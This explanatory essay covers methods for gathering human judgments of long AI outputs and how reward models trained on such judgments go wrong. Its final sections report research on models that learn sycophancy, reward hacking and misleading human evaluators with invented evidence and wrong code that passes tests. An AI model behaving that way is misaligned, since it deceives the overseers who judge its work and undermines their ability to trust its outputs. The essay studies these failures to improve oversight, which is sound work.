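| GPT-5 choosing between the reports directly | 59.9% |
| GPT-5 writing a rubric for each request | 60.8% |
| A smaller model trained to write rubrics | 65.7% |

A general rubric was no better than guessing. Rubrics that GPT-5 wrote for each request did much better, but only slightly better than asking GPT-5 to choose directly. Most of the improvement over direct choice came from training the rubric writer on experts' preferences.

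The learned rubrics also helped train a model that writes research reports. It scored 41.8 on a benchmark before this training, 42.9 after training with general rubrics, 43.4 with GPT-5's rubrics and 49.3 with the learned ones. Model judges scored that benchmark, so the gain may partly reflect what such judges tend to score highly.

The paper treats the 71.4% agreement between its experts as a practical upper limit for the rubric writer. That limit seems too low, because the rubric writer has to match a majority choice, which it could do more often than two individual experts match each other.

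A more serious limit is that the experts judged whole reports, and rubrics trained to predict those judgments can learn the same mistakes. If experts overlook weak evidence, a rubric that gives weight to evidence may match their choices less often and earn less reward. The researchers had also removed reports with obvious factual errors before the experts saw them, so the results are weak evidence of whether learned rubrics would catch such errors.

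### Splitting a long output into shorter passages

Another approach is to split the material instead of the judgment. In 2021, OpenAI trained a version of GPT-3 to summarise whole books this way. The model summarised short passages, then summarised groups of those summaries, and repeated the process until it had one summary of the book. At each stage, people judged summaries of text short enough to read, so they could give feedback without reading the book.

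People who had read the books thought about 5% of the model's summaries were as good as human-written ones. Many of the others read like lists of events. A judge who sees only one passage can tell whether its summary is accurate, but may not know that a minor character in chapter 2 turns out to be the murderer in chapter 30.

Current models can read a whole book at once, so they no longer need this method to summarize one. Judges still face the same problem with long outputs. Splitting a forty-page report among eight people would make checking many of its claims practical. But if page 4 gives a market size of $3 billion and page 30 assumes $5 billion, nobody may notice, because the figures are in different people's sections.

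A team that splits a report by passage should also give one person the whole document to check only for contradictions, gaps and repetition. The people checking passages could list the main figures and assumptions they find, so this person can compare them without relying on memory.

### When to use parts, the whole, or both

The choice depends on whether judges can recognise quality without checking anything, and whether the team can say beforehand what needs checking.

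| Method | Use it when | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Parts | The team can list what matters, each part is easier to judge than the whole, and informed judges broadly agree on the weights | Checking a financial summary against company accounts |
| Whole | Judges can take in both outputs, the important qualities are hard to list, and visible features don't mislead them | Choosing the better of two short stories |
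| Parts, then whole | Some important qualities need checking, while others only become clear from the output as a whole | Comparing two forty-page market reports |

Most comparisons of long professional outputs belong in the last row. Where possible, the people who check the parts should be different from the person who makes the final choice. Otherwise, someone who has spent an hour checking citations may give them too much weight.

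A team doesn't need to use the full process on every pair. It can calculate the difficulty ratio twice, as described earlier, to find the pairs where the full process is most likely to be worth the effort.

The team should compare methods using the same amount of judging time. In the legal study, scoring a pair with a rubric took about as long as five pairwise choices. If each judge has a 60% chance of choosing the better output, a majority of five will be right about 68% of the time, so one rubric judgment would have to be right more often than that. If a hidden flaw reduces each judge's chance to 40%, the majority will be right only about 32% of the time, and one person who finds the flaw is more useful than five who don't look for it.

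## Laying out the comparison and supplying aids

A judge who has to search two reports for the relevant figures may give up before finding them. Putting the figures side by side removes the need to search without changing either report. Researchers tried something similar in supermarkets in the 1970s.

A unit price, such as the price per ounce or per kilogram, lets shoppers compare packs of different sizes. J. Edward Russo tested two ways of showing unit prices in *The Value of Unit Price Information* (1977). Separate tags on the shelf cut shoppers' spending by 1%. When the store also displayed the unit prices on one organised list, shoppers saved 3%, and the market share of store brands rose by 5%. The list probably helped because shoppers could compare prices in one place without remembering them. A judge comparing two reports has a similar difficulty when one gives its market forecast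 on page 4 and the other on page 31.

A list changes choices only if people care about what is on it. Russo, Staelin and colleagues (1986) found in *Nutrition Information in the Supermarket* that lists of vitamins and minerals taught shoppers about nutrition but didn't affect what they bought. A list of added sugar shifted market share from high-sugar cereals to low-sugar ones. Russo and colleagues conclude that such lists work especially well for things people want to avoid. If that holds for reports, a list of suspected errors will influence judges more than a list of strengths.

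Displays may also help most when people aren't trying very hard. Miyazaki, Sprott and Manning (2000), in *Unit prices on retail shelf labels*, found that shoppers who were relatively unconcerned about price noticed and used unit prices more when they were more prominent. The experiments in *Unit pricing matters more when consumers are under time pressure* suggest a similar effect for shoppers in a hurry. Many judges are also in a hurry, like the lawyers who spent about two minutes on a pair of legal documents.

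### Making the options more alike

Reducing the number of differences between options also makes them easier to compare. Researchers who run choice experiments can do this by giving both options the same value on some attributes, a technique they call overlap.

In *Attribute level overlap (and color coding) can reduce task complexity*, Jonker, Donkers and colleagues (2018) randomly assigned 3,320 Dutch adults to five versions of a survey. Each version had 21 choices between two imaginary states of health, each described by five attributes, such as mobility and pain. In the versions with overlap, three of the five attributes were the same for both states. Some versions also used colour, either darker purple for worse health or a coloured background wherever the states differed.

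| Version | Dropped out during the choices | Consistency compared with the plain version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain | 13.7% | |
| Purple shading | 9.8% | about the same |
| Overlap | 9.6% | 33% higher |
| Overlap and highlighted differences | 8.2% | 64% higher |
| Overlap and purple shading | 7.3% | 67% higher |

Consistency here is a number that multiplies the score differences in the choice model. If people split 75–25 on a pair in the plain version, a 67% increase in consistency would make the split about 86–14. Colour alone kept more people in the survey but didn't make their choices more reliable.

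Overlap also changed which attributes people used. Someone who always decides by pain has to consider another attribute when both states have the same level of pain. Overlap reduced the extra weight people gave to the first and last attributes on the list. It also removed a warm-up effect, in which people's first three choices were less consistent than the rest.

A companion paper by the same group, *Effect of level overlap and color coding*, estimates that people considered an average of two of the five attributes in the plain version, three with either overlap or colour, and four with both. These figures appear to come from the same experiment, so they don't independently confirm its results. They suggest that considering more attributes isn't enough to make choices more consistent, since colour alone increased the number considered but not the consistency.

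A later Australian study found that the benefit depends on how researchers build the choices. Jiang, Street and colleagues (2025), in *How do Design Characteristics Affect Respondent Engagement?*, used the same five health attributes with 1,432 people and made two of them equal in the versions with overlap. They chose the combinations of attribute levels by four different methods, then used a latent-class model to estimate how many people considered everything or nothing:

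| Method for choosing combinations | Considered everything, without and with overlap | Considered nothing, without and with overlap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Generators (a mathematical construction) | 28.4%, 30.8% | 15.0%, 21.5% |
| Ngene software | 24.6%, 54.2% | 8.5%, 22.9% |
| SAS software | 22.3%, 49.4% | 12.3%, 17.6% |
| Bayesian method in R | 22.6%, 28.2% | 17.8%, 14.1% |

Under all four methods, overlap raised the share of people who considered everything, though the increase ranged from 2 to 30 percentage points. Under three of the methods, it also raised the share who seemed to consider nothing. Perhaps an easier screen encouraged some people to stop thinking. Alternatively, someone who considers only pain has to guess whenever the options are equally painful, so the model may misclassify them as considering nothing. Still, the people classified as considering nothing seem to have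 been less careful. They spent a median of 3.2 minutes on the 21 choices, compared with 6.3 minutes for people who considered everything.

Collectors can remove differences between two reports that shouldn't affect the label, although they can't make independently written reports equally accurate. If layout isn't part of the intended standard, they can put both reports into the same template, with the same fonts and citation style. They can also create a pair by editing one report, so that the two versions differ only in the quality of the evidence. Such a pair provides no information about the attributes the two versions share, which is why Jonker and colleagues suspect that a moderate amount of overlap is best.

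*The Fold-in, Fold-out Design for DCE Choice Tasks* adapts the idea to comparisons with many attributes. Participants compared two lung patients on 15 attributes, which the researchers grouped into domains such as breathing symptoms and mental problems. In a "folded-in" domain, every attribute had the same level for a given patient, so one phrase could describe them all. The other domains showed each attribute separately. Someone collecting feedback on a report with 27 criteria could group the criteria in the same way, but could not use the rest of the method, because the researchers set the levels in each folded-in domain to match, and a real report can have good sources for one claim and bad sources for the next.

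### Giving judges a reason to look

People may ignore information because they have little to gain from using it. *Modeling Eye Movements During Decision Making* (Wedel, Pieters and van der Lans, 2022) cites eye-tracking research in which participants used up to 20% more of the attribute information when they had a real incentive to choose what they wanted. In marketing studies, this incentive is often a chance to receive the chosen product.

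"Up to 20%" is a maximum, and using more information doesn't guarantee a better choice. Rewards for accuracy made no clear difference in the earlier experiments on shared attributes and on estimating quantities. Higher stakes seem to reduce skimming more than they reduce mistakes people make while trying their best.

Judges rarely have any use for the report they choose, so whoever collects the feedback has to give them a reason to choose carefully. The collector can pay a bonus for correct choices on pairs with known answers. A bonus for agreeing with other judges is cheaper because it needs no known answers, but it can make shared errors worse. For example, a judge who finds a false figure on page 30 would earn more by ignoring it if the other judges are likely to miss it.

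### Splitting, fading and linking claims in DxHF

Shi and colleagues built DxHF to help judges with the reading, remembering and matching that a comparison requires. It applies the principle of decomposition to the text, so judges still give one overall label. The screen prepares two responses in three steps:

1. **Splitting.** Software divides each response into sentences, and GPT-4 breaks these into claims that contain one piece of information each. A sentence about an actor who has written and directed two short films produces one claim about writing them and another about directing them. The prompt asks GPT-4 to reuse the original words.
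2. **Fading.** A second model scores each claim from 0 to 1 for relevance to the user's request. The screen shows less relevant claims in paler grey.
3. **Linking.** The software compares the meaning of claims across the two responses and draws a line between similar ones. GPT-4 supplies a keyword for each link.

The claims appear in two columns between the original responses. When the judge points at a claim, the screen highlights any claims linked to it in the other response. The judge can sort the claims by relevance, or hide them and read only the original text.

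Shi and colleagues first tested the idea on simulated judges. They had a language model score 50 pairs of responses, either whole or claim by claim, and then added random error to the choices. Judging claim by claim helped most when the simulated judges were very unreliable, and the benefit levelled off as they became more reliable. The experiment with people is better evidence, because the simulation gave every claim equal importance, which people don't do.

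For that experiment, 160 people made five comparisons with DxHF and five with an ordinary screen. Each time, they chose the response they thought was more helpful and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Their choices matched the reference answers 66.3% of the time with DxHF and 61.6% with the ordinary screen. If the screens were equally good, chance would produce a gap this large about 3% of the time. DxHF added 18 seconds per comparison on average.

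When the researchers left out people who gave the top confidence rating, the gain was 6.4 percentage points among the remaining 138. This fits the idea that help matters most to people who are unsure. But these 138 people made up most of the sample, and the screen may have affected how confident they felt, so the difference between 4.7 and 6.4 points isn't strong evidence for that idea.

DxHF seems to have improved one person's answers almost as much as adding two more people would have. If three people each have a 61.6% chance of matching the reference answer and make independent errors, their majority vote will match it about 67% of the time. Shi and colleagues excluded people who answered in less than 10 seconds, so two extra judgments would take at least 20 seconds, and probably much longer. On these pairs, using DxHF would take less time than adding two people.

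It is harder to say whether the labels were better. The reference answers came from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of choices that earlier crowd workers made after reading ordinary text. If those workers missed a false claim and a DxHF user caught it, the DxHF user's answer would count as wrong. The 4.7-point gain therefore measures closer agreement with the earlier workers, which may not mean closer agreement with the intended standard.

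The study also used only ten pairs, and they were unlike long professional outputs. The responses had at least five sentences and differed in length by no more than 30 words, and the researchers removed questions that needed specialist knowledge. These choices were sensible for a study of crowd workers, but they leave out most of the difficulties of comparing two market reports.

A smaller study removed one feature at a time. Thirty-six people made three comparisons with each version, or 108 per version:

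| Version | Matched the reference answer | Usefulness rating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full DxHF | 66.7% | 4.31 |
| Without links | 65.7% | 3.94 |
| Without fading | about 63% | 3.81 |

People found the full version more useful, but its lead in accuracy over the version without links comes from a single judgment. The study is too small to establish which feature improves accuracy.

Shi and colleagues write that DxHF suits factual or task-oriented comparisons and is a poor fit for judging tone, style or coherence. One participant warned that people might analyse the claims without reading the text as a whole. Others found the extra information distracting when the question was simple.

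Two long reports with 200 claims each would give the judge 400 claims to look through. Unlinked claims could be useful because they point to subjects that only one report covers. DxHF only links claims in different responses, so the links don't help with contradictions inside a report. A version for long reports could also link claims about the same quantity within a report, so that conflicting figures from different pages appear side by side.

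### Checking claims by search and by running code

Even with a clearer layout, a judge may not know whether a claim is true. In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) gave model judges tools for checking. One tool splits a response into separate facts, rewrites each so that it makes sense alone, and searches the web for support. Others run code to test programs and calculations. A model first decides which tools suit the response, then consults their results when choosing between the two responses being compared.

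This fact-checker is based on an earlier one that first discarded facts irrelevant to the question. Findeis and colleagues removed that step because they wanted to check every fact. DxHF, by contrast, fades less relevant claims. Fading may help a judge find the answer to the user's question, but may also make the judge miss a false figure in a paragraph that seems unimportant.

To test the fact-checker, the researchers had a model write two long factual answers to each question and then put errors into one. With a simple prompt, GPT-4o chose the intact answer 63% of the time without the tool and 81% with it. With a more detailed prompt that told GPT-4o to write its own answer first, the tool raised this only from 78% to 80%. Much of the tool's benefit could therefore also come from better instructions.

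People without these tools judged the same pairs and called 18% of them ties. When they chose an answer, they picked the intact one about 77% of the time. So in 100 comparisons, they would pick the intact answer about 63 times and the other about 19 times.

Running code made a larger difference. Findeis and colleagues paired correct solutions to hard programming problems with faulty solutions written by GPT-4. Without tools, model judges chose the correct solution only 26% to 42% of the time, perhaps because they preferred code that resembled their own. With the detailed prompt, running the code raised the rate from 38% to 72%.

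The tools didn't always help. On hard maths problems, the detailed prompt without tools did better than any version with them. On easy programming problems, where the model judges were right more than 97% of the time without tools, adding them lowered accuracy by up to 9 points. In 18 of 30 failures the researchers inspected, the model made the wrong choice both with and without the tools. Current models are much stronger than the ones in this study, so these rates are out of date, but checking can still add noise to an easy comparison.

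People may use the results of a check differently than a model does. In a 2024 study, Chenglei Si and colleagues had 80 crowd workers decide whether claims were true with help from search results, a language model's explanations, or both. People given explanations were faster than those given search results and about as accurate, but they relied too much on explanations that were wrong. Explanations that argued both sides reduced this overreliance but did not make people significantly more accurate than search results did. Combining an explanation with search results was no better than search results alone.

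Researchers at Google DeepMind reached a similar conclusion in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025). An AI fact-checking assistant made people more accurate, but they relied on it too much when it displayed its own verdict, explanation and confidence. When it showed only search results and evidence, they were better at deciding when to trust it.

This suggests showing judges of research reports each important claim beside the passage from its source. If market growth is 12% in the report and 7% in the source, the judge can see the discrepancy without trusting a label that marks the claim "false". Comparing the two takes longer than reading a verdict, but a wrong search result is easier to notice than a wrong verdict.

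### Critiques written by a model

A critique can reveal faults that a search can't, such as a conclusion that doesn't follow from the evidence. In 2022, OpenAI trained models to criticise summaries and found that people who saw the critiques noticed about 50% more flaws. The critiques also helped people find flaws that others had deliberately added to mislead them.

OpenAI's 2024 work on CriticGPT extended this to code. On code with naturally occurring errors, reviewers preferred the model's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases, but the model also reported bugs that didn't exist. A person working with the model caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer false ones, so people were rejecting some of the false criticisms. OpenAI warned that invented bugs could still lead people into mistakes they would otherwise have avoided.

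The harm from false criticisms depends on how common real flaws are. Suppose a critic examines 1,000 reports, of which 100 contain a serious flaw. It flags 80 of the flawed reports and 20% of the 900 sound ones, so 180 of its 260 flags are false. A judge who checks each flag will find 80 flawed reports, but one who accepts every flag will be wrong more than twice as often as right. Tests that use only flawed outputs can't reveal this problem.

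One safeguard is to have models argue both sides. In a 2024 debate study by Akbir Khan and colleagues, people answered questions about stories they couldn't read while two models defended different answers and quoted the text. They were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help. A collector could similarly show a critique of each report, with page references for every criticism. But the study's questions had right answers, and debate may help less when people are judging which of two sound reports is better.

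An aid can also make a panel's majority vote less accurate even though it makes each judge more accurate. In the earlier example of 25 independent judges who each had a 60% chance of being right, the majority was right about 85% of the time. Suppose they all read and follow the same critique, which favours the better report on 80% of pairs. Each judge is then right 80% of the time, but the majority's accuracy drops to 80%, because they all make the same mistakes. Giving different judges critiques from different models would help, provided the models don't tend to err on the same pairs.

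### When the aid becomes the new shortcut

All of these aids direct attention to something, and people may then give it too much weight. In the experiment by Jonker and colleagues, highlighting the differences made people give more weight to severe health problems and less to moderate ones, even though the descriptions of health hadn't changed.

Peasgood, Carlton and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding decision-making strategies in discrete choice experiment tasks when valuing health states*, interviewed 21 Australian adults about how they made such choices. Participants liked the purple shading and said it helped them find differences. But some relied on it so heavily that they skipped any attribute with the same colour on both sides, or counted colours to decide. Some also overlooked a difference in how many years each person would live. They thought this might have happened because that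 line had no colour or no heading.

Skipping an attribute that is equal on both sides can be a mistake, because it can affect how to judge the differences. Ten years of severe pain is worse than two, but a reader who skips "severe pain" sees only that one period is longer. Similarly, suppose two reports rely on the same survey of 40 people, and one presents its forecast as certain while the other calls it a rough guess. A display that fades the shared survey hides the reason to prefer the cautious report.

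An attribute can count for more simply because its number is larger, in type or in value. Walton College's *The Simple Pricing Shift That Drives More Sales* advises retailers that unit prices influence shoppers more when they are printed in larger type. It also suggests that "$8 for 2 pounds" may make shoppers think more about price than "$8 for 32 ounces", because the price is the larger number in the first version. Displaying "14 citation errors" in large red type could likewise lead raters to give citations more weight.

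Even an aid that draws attention to the right attribute can produce a wrong label. In the version of the earlier example where Report A is better overall (7.20 to 7.00), Report B is one point more accurate. If a fact-checking display leads the judge to give accuracy 1.6 times its proper weight, they will choose B. This is another case of the prominence effect, here caused by the collector.

Collectors can reduce the risk by covering several important attributes, not only those that software checks easily. They should apply the aid equally to both reports. If the fact-checker examines 30 claims in one report and 10 in the other, the first will probably seem to have more errors. A screen for finding errors shouldn't fade any text, because nobody knows beforehand which paragraphs contain errors.

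### Choosing an aid

| Aid | Error it targets | Measured gain | Cost | Side effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One list of comparable figures | Failing to compare figures that are far apart | Shoppers saved 3%, against 1% with separate tags | Someone has to extract the figures | Listed figures may count for too much |
| Overlap | Ignoring less prominent attributes | Choices 33% more consistent | Pairs reveal nothing about shared attributes | More people seemed to consider nothing in three of four designs |
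| Overlap with colour | Missing the remaining differences | Choices 64% to 67% more consistent | Someone has to mark differences or score attributes | Some people counted colours or missed uncoloured differences |
| Real stakes | Skimming | Up to 20% more information used | Bonuses and pairs with known answers | Rewards for agreement can reinforce shared errors |
| DxHF | Losing track of matching points | 4.7 points closer to earlier labels | 18 seconds per comparison | May hide faded claims and break up the text |
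| Search | Accepting false claims | 2 to 18 points for GPT-4o as a judge | Searches for every claim | People may trust a wrong verdict |
| Running code | Choosing faulty code that looks right | 34 points for a model judge with a detailed prompt | A safe place to run the code | Up to 9 points worse on easy problems |
| Critiques | Missing flaws of many kinds | About 50% more flaws found in summaries | Time to check each criticism | False criticisms, which a whole panel may share |

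The gains in the table aren't comparable, because the studies measured different things, and none of them tested people on forty-page reports. The choice of aid should depend on which error the collector expects. If judges miss false figures, showing the source passages is a better first step than rearranging the text. If they notice the important differences but can't keep track of them, a list or linked claims may be enough. If the judgment is mostly about tone or coherence, plain text with enough time to read it is probably safest.

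## Training a reward model on judgments that miss attributes

Better displays and fact-checking help judges notice more, but judges will still miss some attributes of long outputs. Developers therefore need to know how training affects the attributes missing from the labels.

Suppose all judges choose between research reports based on completeness, clarity and layout, and none of them checks accuracy. Learning to score accuracy wouldn't help a reward model predict their choices. The model may still give accurate reports higher scores, because carefully written reports are often both accurate and clear. But it will do so only as long as accuracy and clarity go together, and training another model to maximize these scores can produce reports that are clear but inaccurate.

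Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training makes a trait more common. They analyse an idealised version of RLHF, which raises the reward as far as it can while paying a penalty for moving away from the original model. Roughly, a trait spreads if it goes with higher reward among the outputs the original model already writes, and becomes rarer if it goes with lower reward. In the simplest case, every output with the trait scores the same amount higher than every output without it:

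new odds of the trait = old odds × e^(training strength × score gap)

Suppose 30% of a model's reports contain padding, and judges choose a padded report over an otherwise equal one 55% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the padded report's score is then 0.20 higher.

| Training strength | Share of reports with padding |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 30% |
| 5 | 54% |
| 10 | 76% |
| 20 | 96% |

So strong training can put padding in nearly every report, even though judges preferred it only slightly.

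The same rule applies to accuracy, even though no judge assesses it. Training for clarity will make accurate reports more common if the original model's accurate reports are also its clearest. But training for completeness will make them less common if checking sources leaves less room for extra sections and tables.

### When attributes compete for the same resources

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove what happens when attributes do compete. In their model, a person cares about several attributes but gives a machine a goal that mentions only some of them. They assume that:

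- The person always prefers more of each attribute.
- Resources are limited, so the machine eventually has to give up some of one attribute to get more of another.
- The machine pushes the stated goal as high as it can, and nobody changes the goal.
- Each attribute has a minimum below which it can't fall.

Their first theorem is that if the machine settles on a final result, every attribute missing from the goal is at its minimum. If a missing attribute were above its minimum, the machine could still lower it a little to raise an attribute in the goal.

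The second theorem concerns how bad the result can get. It applies when pushing far enough in any direction eventually becomes impossible or undesirable, as can happen when each attribute has diminishing returns. Total value then ends up at or below any given level, however low, provided that a missing attribute can fall far enough.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a system that recommends content. The designers care equally about ad revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being, but put only the first two in the goal because the others are hard to measure. The squares of the four attributes can't add up to more than 100. Suppose the system starts with high diversity and well-being, and no attribute can fall below zero. It might develop like this:

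| Stage | Ad revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Stated goal | True total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimising the incomplete goal helps at first, so a designer who checked partway through would be pleased with the results. The final loss is modest here because nothing can fall below zero. A research report's accuracy can't fall below zero either, but a client who acts on an invented market size can lose far more than the report was worth.

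Real training is less extreme than the case the theorem describes. Developers penalise large departures from the original model and limit how long they train. A more capable model may also write reports that are both better laid out and more accurate. The theorem is therefore better read as a warning about where very heavy training leads than as a forecast.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, get a milder result without assuming that the machine ignores everything outside the goal. They adapt a 1991 theory by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, in which employees shift effort towards the tasks their employer can measure. In Wang and Huang's version, an AI system is guided partly by the evaluation's weights and partly by the true weights.

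In the earlier example with six attributes, accuracy has a true weight of 0.35 and layout 0.05. Judges who see only completeness, clarity and layout give layout a weight of 0.17 and accuracy none. If the system follows the judges' weights and the true weights equally, accuracy ends up with 0.175 and layout with 0.108. Accuracy should count seven times as much as layout, but counts only 1.6 times as much. The proof assumes that effort on one attribute doesn't improve the others. But checking sources for accuracy can also turn up points that make the output more complete, so the real shift may be smaller.

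### Close differences and hidden differences

Judges don't usually ignore an attribute on every pair. They may catch a false figure in the summary and miss one in the appendix. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, allows for this by changing the link between quality and choice. The log-odds of a choice are the natural logarithm of its odds. In the Bradley-Terry model they equal the difference between the two scores, whereas in Xing's model:

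log-odds of choosing A = default + attention multiplier × true difference

The true difference is how much better A is by the intended standard. The attention multiplier measures how strongly that difference affects judges' choices, where 0 means no effect and 1 means full effect. The default covers anything that influences their choices regardless of the true difference, such as reading order or a preference for bullet points.

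The equation's form comes from the economic theory of rational inattention, in which people gather information only while it is worth the effort. The multiplier is lower when information is harder to get. Xing uses the theory to motivate the equation but doesn't fully derive it, so the equation is best treated as a reasonable simplification.

All three of these situations produce the same 55–45 split:

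| Situation | Default | Attention multiplier | True difference | Judges choosing A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The reports are almost equally good | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 55% |
| A is much better, but the reason is hard to see | 0 | 0.1 | 2 | 55% |
| B is much better, but A looks better | 0.4 | 0.1 | −2 | 55% |

Xing calls the first kind of comparison "hard because close" and the second "hard because hidden." If judges paid full attention and had no default, 88% would choose A in the second row and 88% would choose B in the third. Training a reward model on the labels produces the same small score gap in all three cases.

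The difficulty ratio is wrong when two reports differ only in something that judges don't check, but a low attention multiplier covers this case too.

Low attention does little harm to a ranking if it is equally low on every pair. An attention multiplier of 0.5 on every pair halves all the score gaps but leaves the order the same. A consistent default, such as always giving long reports the same bonus, can do more damage. The Bradley-Terry model fits these choices perfectly with scores that combine quality and length, so the fit doesn't reveal a problem even when a long, weak report scores above a short, strong one.

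### How correct majorities can produce the wrong ranking

Uneven attention can reverse a ranking even when there are no defaults and most judges choose correctly on every pair. In Xing's example, the true values are 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. Suppose these are three reports. B and C are easy to compare because they follow the same outline, while A takes a different approach and is hard to compare with either.

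| Pair | True difference | Attention multiplier | Judges choosing the better report | Bradley-Terry fit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A over B | 1 | 0.4 | 60% | 47% |
| A over C | 2 | 0.2 | 60% | 73% |
| B over C | 1 | 2.0 | 88% | 75% |

The fitted scores are 1.11 for B, 0.98 for A and 0 for C, so B ranks first. When every pair gets the same number of comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model ranks the reports by total wins. If judges compare each pair 100 times, A wins 60 + 60 = 120 comparisons, B wins 40 + 88 = 128, and C wins 40 + 12 = 52. B gets more wins than A because judges easily see that B is better than C.

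The ranking also depends on how often judges compare each pair. If judges compared A with B 150 times and the other pairs 100 times each, with the same win rates, A would come first. Collecting ten times as many labels in the original proportions would reduce the statistical uncertainty but leave the ranking wrong.

With three reports, anyone can see from the win rates that A beat both others. This is much harder to see in a real dataset, where most pairs have only one label and A, B and C might be three styles of report, each spread over thousands of pairs.

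### What more labels can and can't do

Low attention also makes it expensive to find out which of two outputs is better. Xing proves a minimum number of labels for any method, however clever, when there is no default and the attention multiplier is known:

n ≥ 2(1 − 2e)² / [mg × tanh(mg/2)]

Here *m* is the attention multiplier, *g* is the size of the true difference, *e* is the acceptable error rate, and tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, which is close to *x* when *x* is small. For a true difference of 1 and a 5% error rate, the numerator is 2 × 0.9² = 1.62. With full attention, the denominator is 1 × 0.462, so the fraction is 3.5, which rounds up to 4 labels. With a multiplier of 0.1, the denominator is 0.1 × 0.04996, and the fraction rounds up to 325 labels.

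| Attention multiplier | Minimum for any method | Needed for a majority vote of independent judges |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4 | 11 |
| 0.1 | 325 | about 1,080 |
| 0.01 | about 32,400 | about 108,000 |

Cutting attention to a tenth multiplies the number of labels needed by about 100. Similarly, an aid that doubled a low attention multiplier would cut the number of labels needed to about a quarter. If judges had to spend twice as long on each pair to use the aid, total judging time would still fall by half. Nobody has measured how the multiplier changes with time spent on long reports, so anyone collecting labels would have to test this.

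The calculation assumes no default. Suppose the true difference is 1, the multiplier is 0.1, and the worse report has better formatting, which adds a default of −0.2. The log-odds of choosing the better report are then −0.2 + 0.1 = −0.1, so 52.5% of judges choose the worse report, and a larger panel is more likely to choose it than a smaller one.

Collecting more labels also can't tell a developer which situation they are in. With a million labels, they would know very precisely that 55% of judges chose A, but all three rows of the earlier table predict exactly 55%. Xing proves more generally that for any assumed set of true values, even one that reverses the real order, some set of defaults reproduces the observed choice rates perfectly. Even if every default is zero, any values that rank the majority's choice higher in each pair will fit, because the attention multipliers can be set to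 match the observed rates. A larger reward model doesn't help, because it would learn from the same choice rates.

*From Observation to Intervention* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about users with confirmation bias. Their behaviour can be identical to that of unbiased users in a setting where the rewards have a different scale.

### Looking for uneven attention in Chatbot Arena votes

Labels can't identify the attention multipliers, but they can show signs of uneven attention. In the example with A, B and C, the log-odds are 0.4 for A over B, 2.0 for B over C, and −0.4 for C over A, which add up to 2.0. If a single set of scores had produced the choices, the sum would be zero, because the gaps between the scores would cancel out. The sum can be nonzero even when preferences aren't circular, as in this example, where A beats both of the other reports.

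The cyclic share is the fraction of the squared log-odds that no set of scores can reproduce, about 31% in this example. Xing measured it in a public set of 57,477 Chatbot Arena comparisons between 64 models. Dropping ties and pairs of models with fewer than 100 decisive votes left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs among 32 models.

The cyclic share was 4.2%. Even random variation in votes creates some cyclic share, so Xing simulated 2,000 sets of votes from the best Bradley-Terry fit. The simulated sets had an average share of 2.5%, and 95% were below 3.5%. Random variation alone is therefore unlikely to explain the observed share (p = 0.008).

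Xing concedes that there could be explanations other than uneven attention. The votes come from many voters and prompts, and pooling groups with different preferences can create a cyclic share even if everyone pays full attention. The site also chose which pairs of models to compare. The result weakens when ties count as half a win for each side (p = 0.06) and disappears when the analysis also includes pairs with few votes.

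The effect is also small. The best set of scores loses about 0.003 bits per vote, and some of that is noise. So the test gives fairly good evidence that the Bradley-Terry model isn't exactly right for these votes, but weak evidence about why. A low cyclic share wouldn't rule out that judges are missing attributes. If every judge ignores accuracy on every pair and weighs everything else consistently, a single set of scores can fit their choices perfectly and the cyclic share is zero.

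### What happened to models trained on flawed approval

In the best-known experiment on this, reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, then asked people to judge whether the outputs were correct. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes for each answer and could consult the passage. Ten students had ten minutes for each program and could run their own tests.

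| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions, reward model trained on Chatbot Arena preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, reward model trained on judgments of similar answers | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, reward for passing the two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

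Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The trained models gave more consistent arguments for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the students wrote, even though the students spent slightly longer on these programs and wrote slightly more tests. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often.

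Later work casts doubt on how realistic the question-answering experiment was. In ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll examined the code and found that it cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the examples didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model never saw the passage, so training could teach a model to sound convincing but not to answer correctly.

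Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with Chatbot Arena preferences, using a newer model, full passages and a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning. This time, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they withheld the missing information again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They didn't repeat the human evaluation or retrain the programming model, although they found that the software had also cut off about a third of the programming problems.

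Wen and colleagues reply to the critique in the version posted on the forum LessWrong, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They argue that many companies shorten inputs during training, and say they withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long source.

A reward model that never sees the source is a reasonable stand-in for judges who never check it, so the experiment shows what training can do when judges pay almost no attention to correctness. It can't show how often ordinary RLHF is that bad. The 72% result suggests that training can improve accuracy when the reward depends on information that both the model and the reward model can see.

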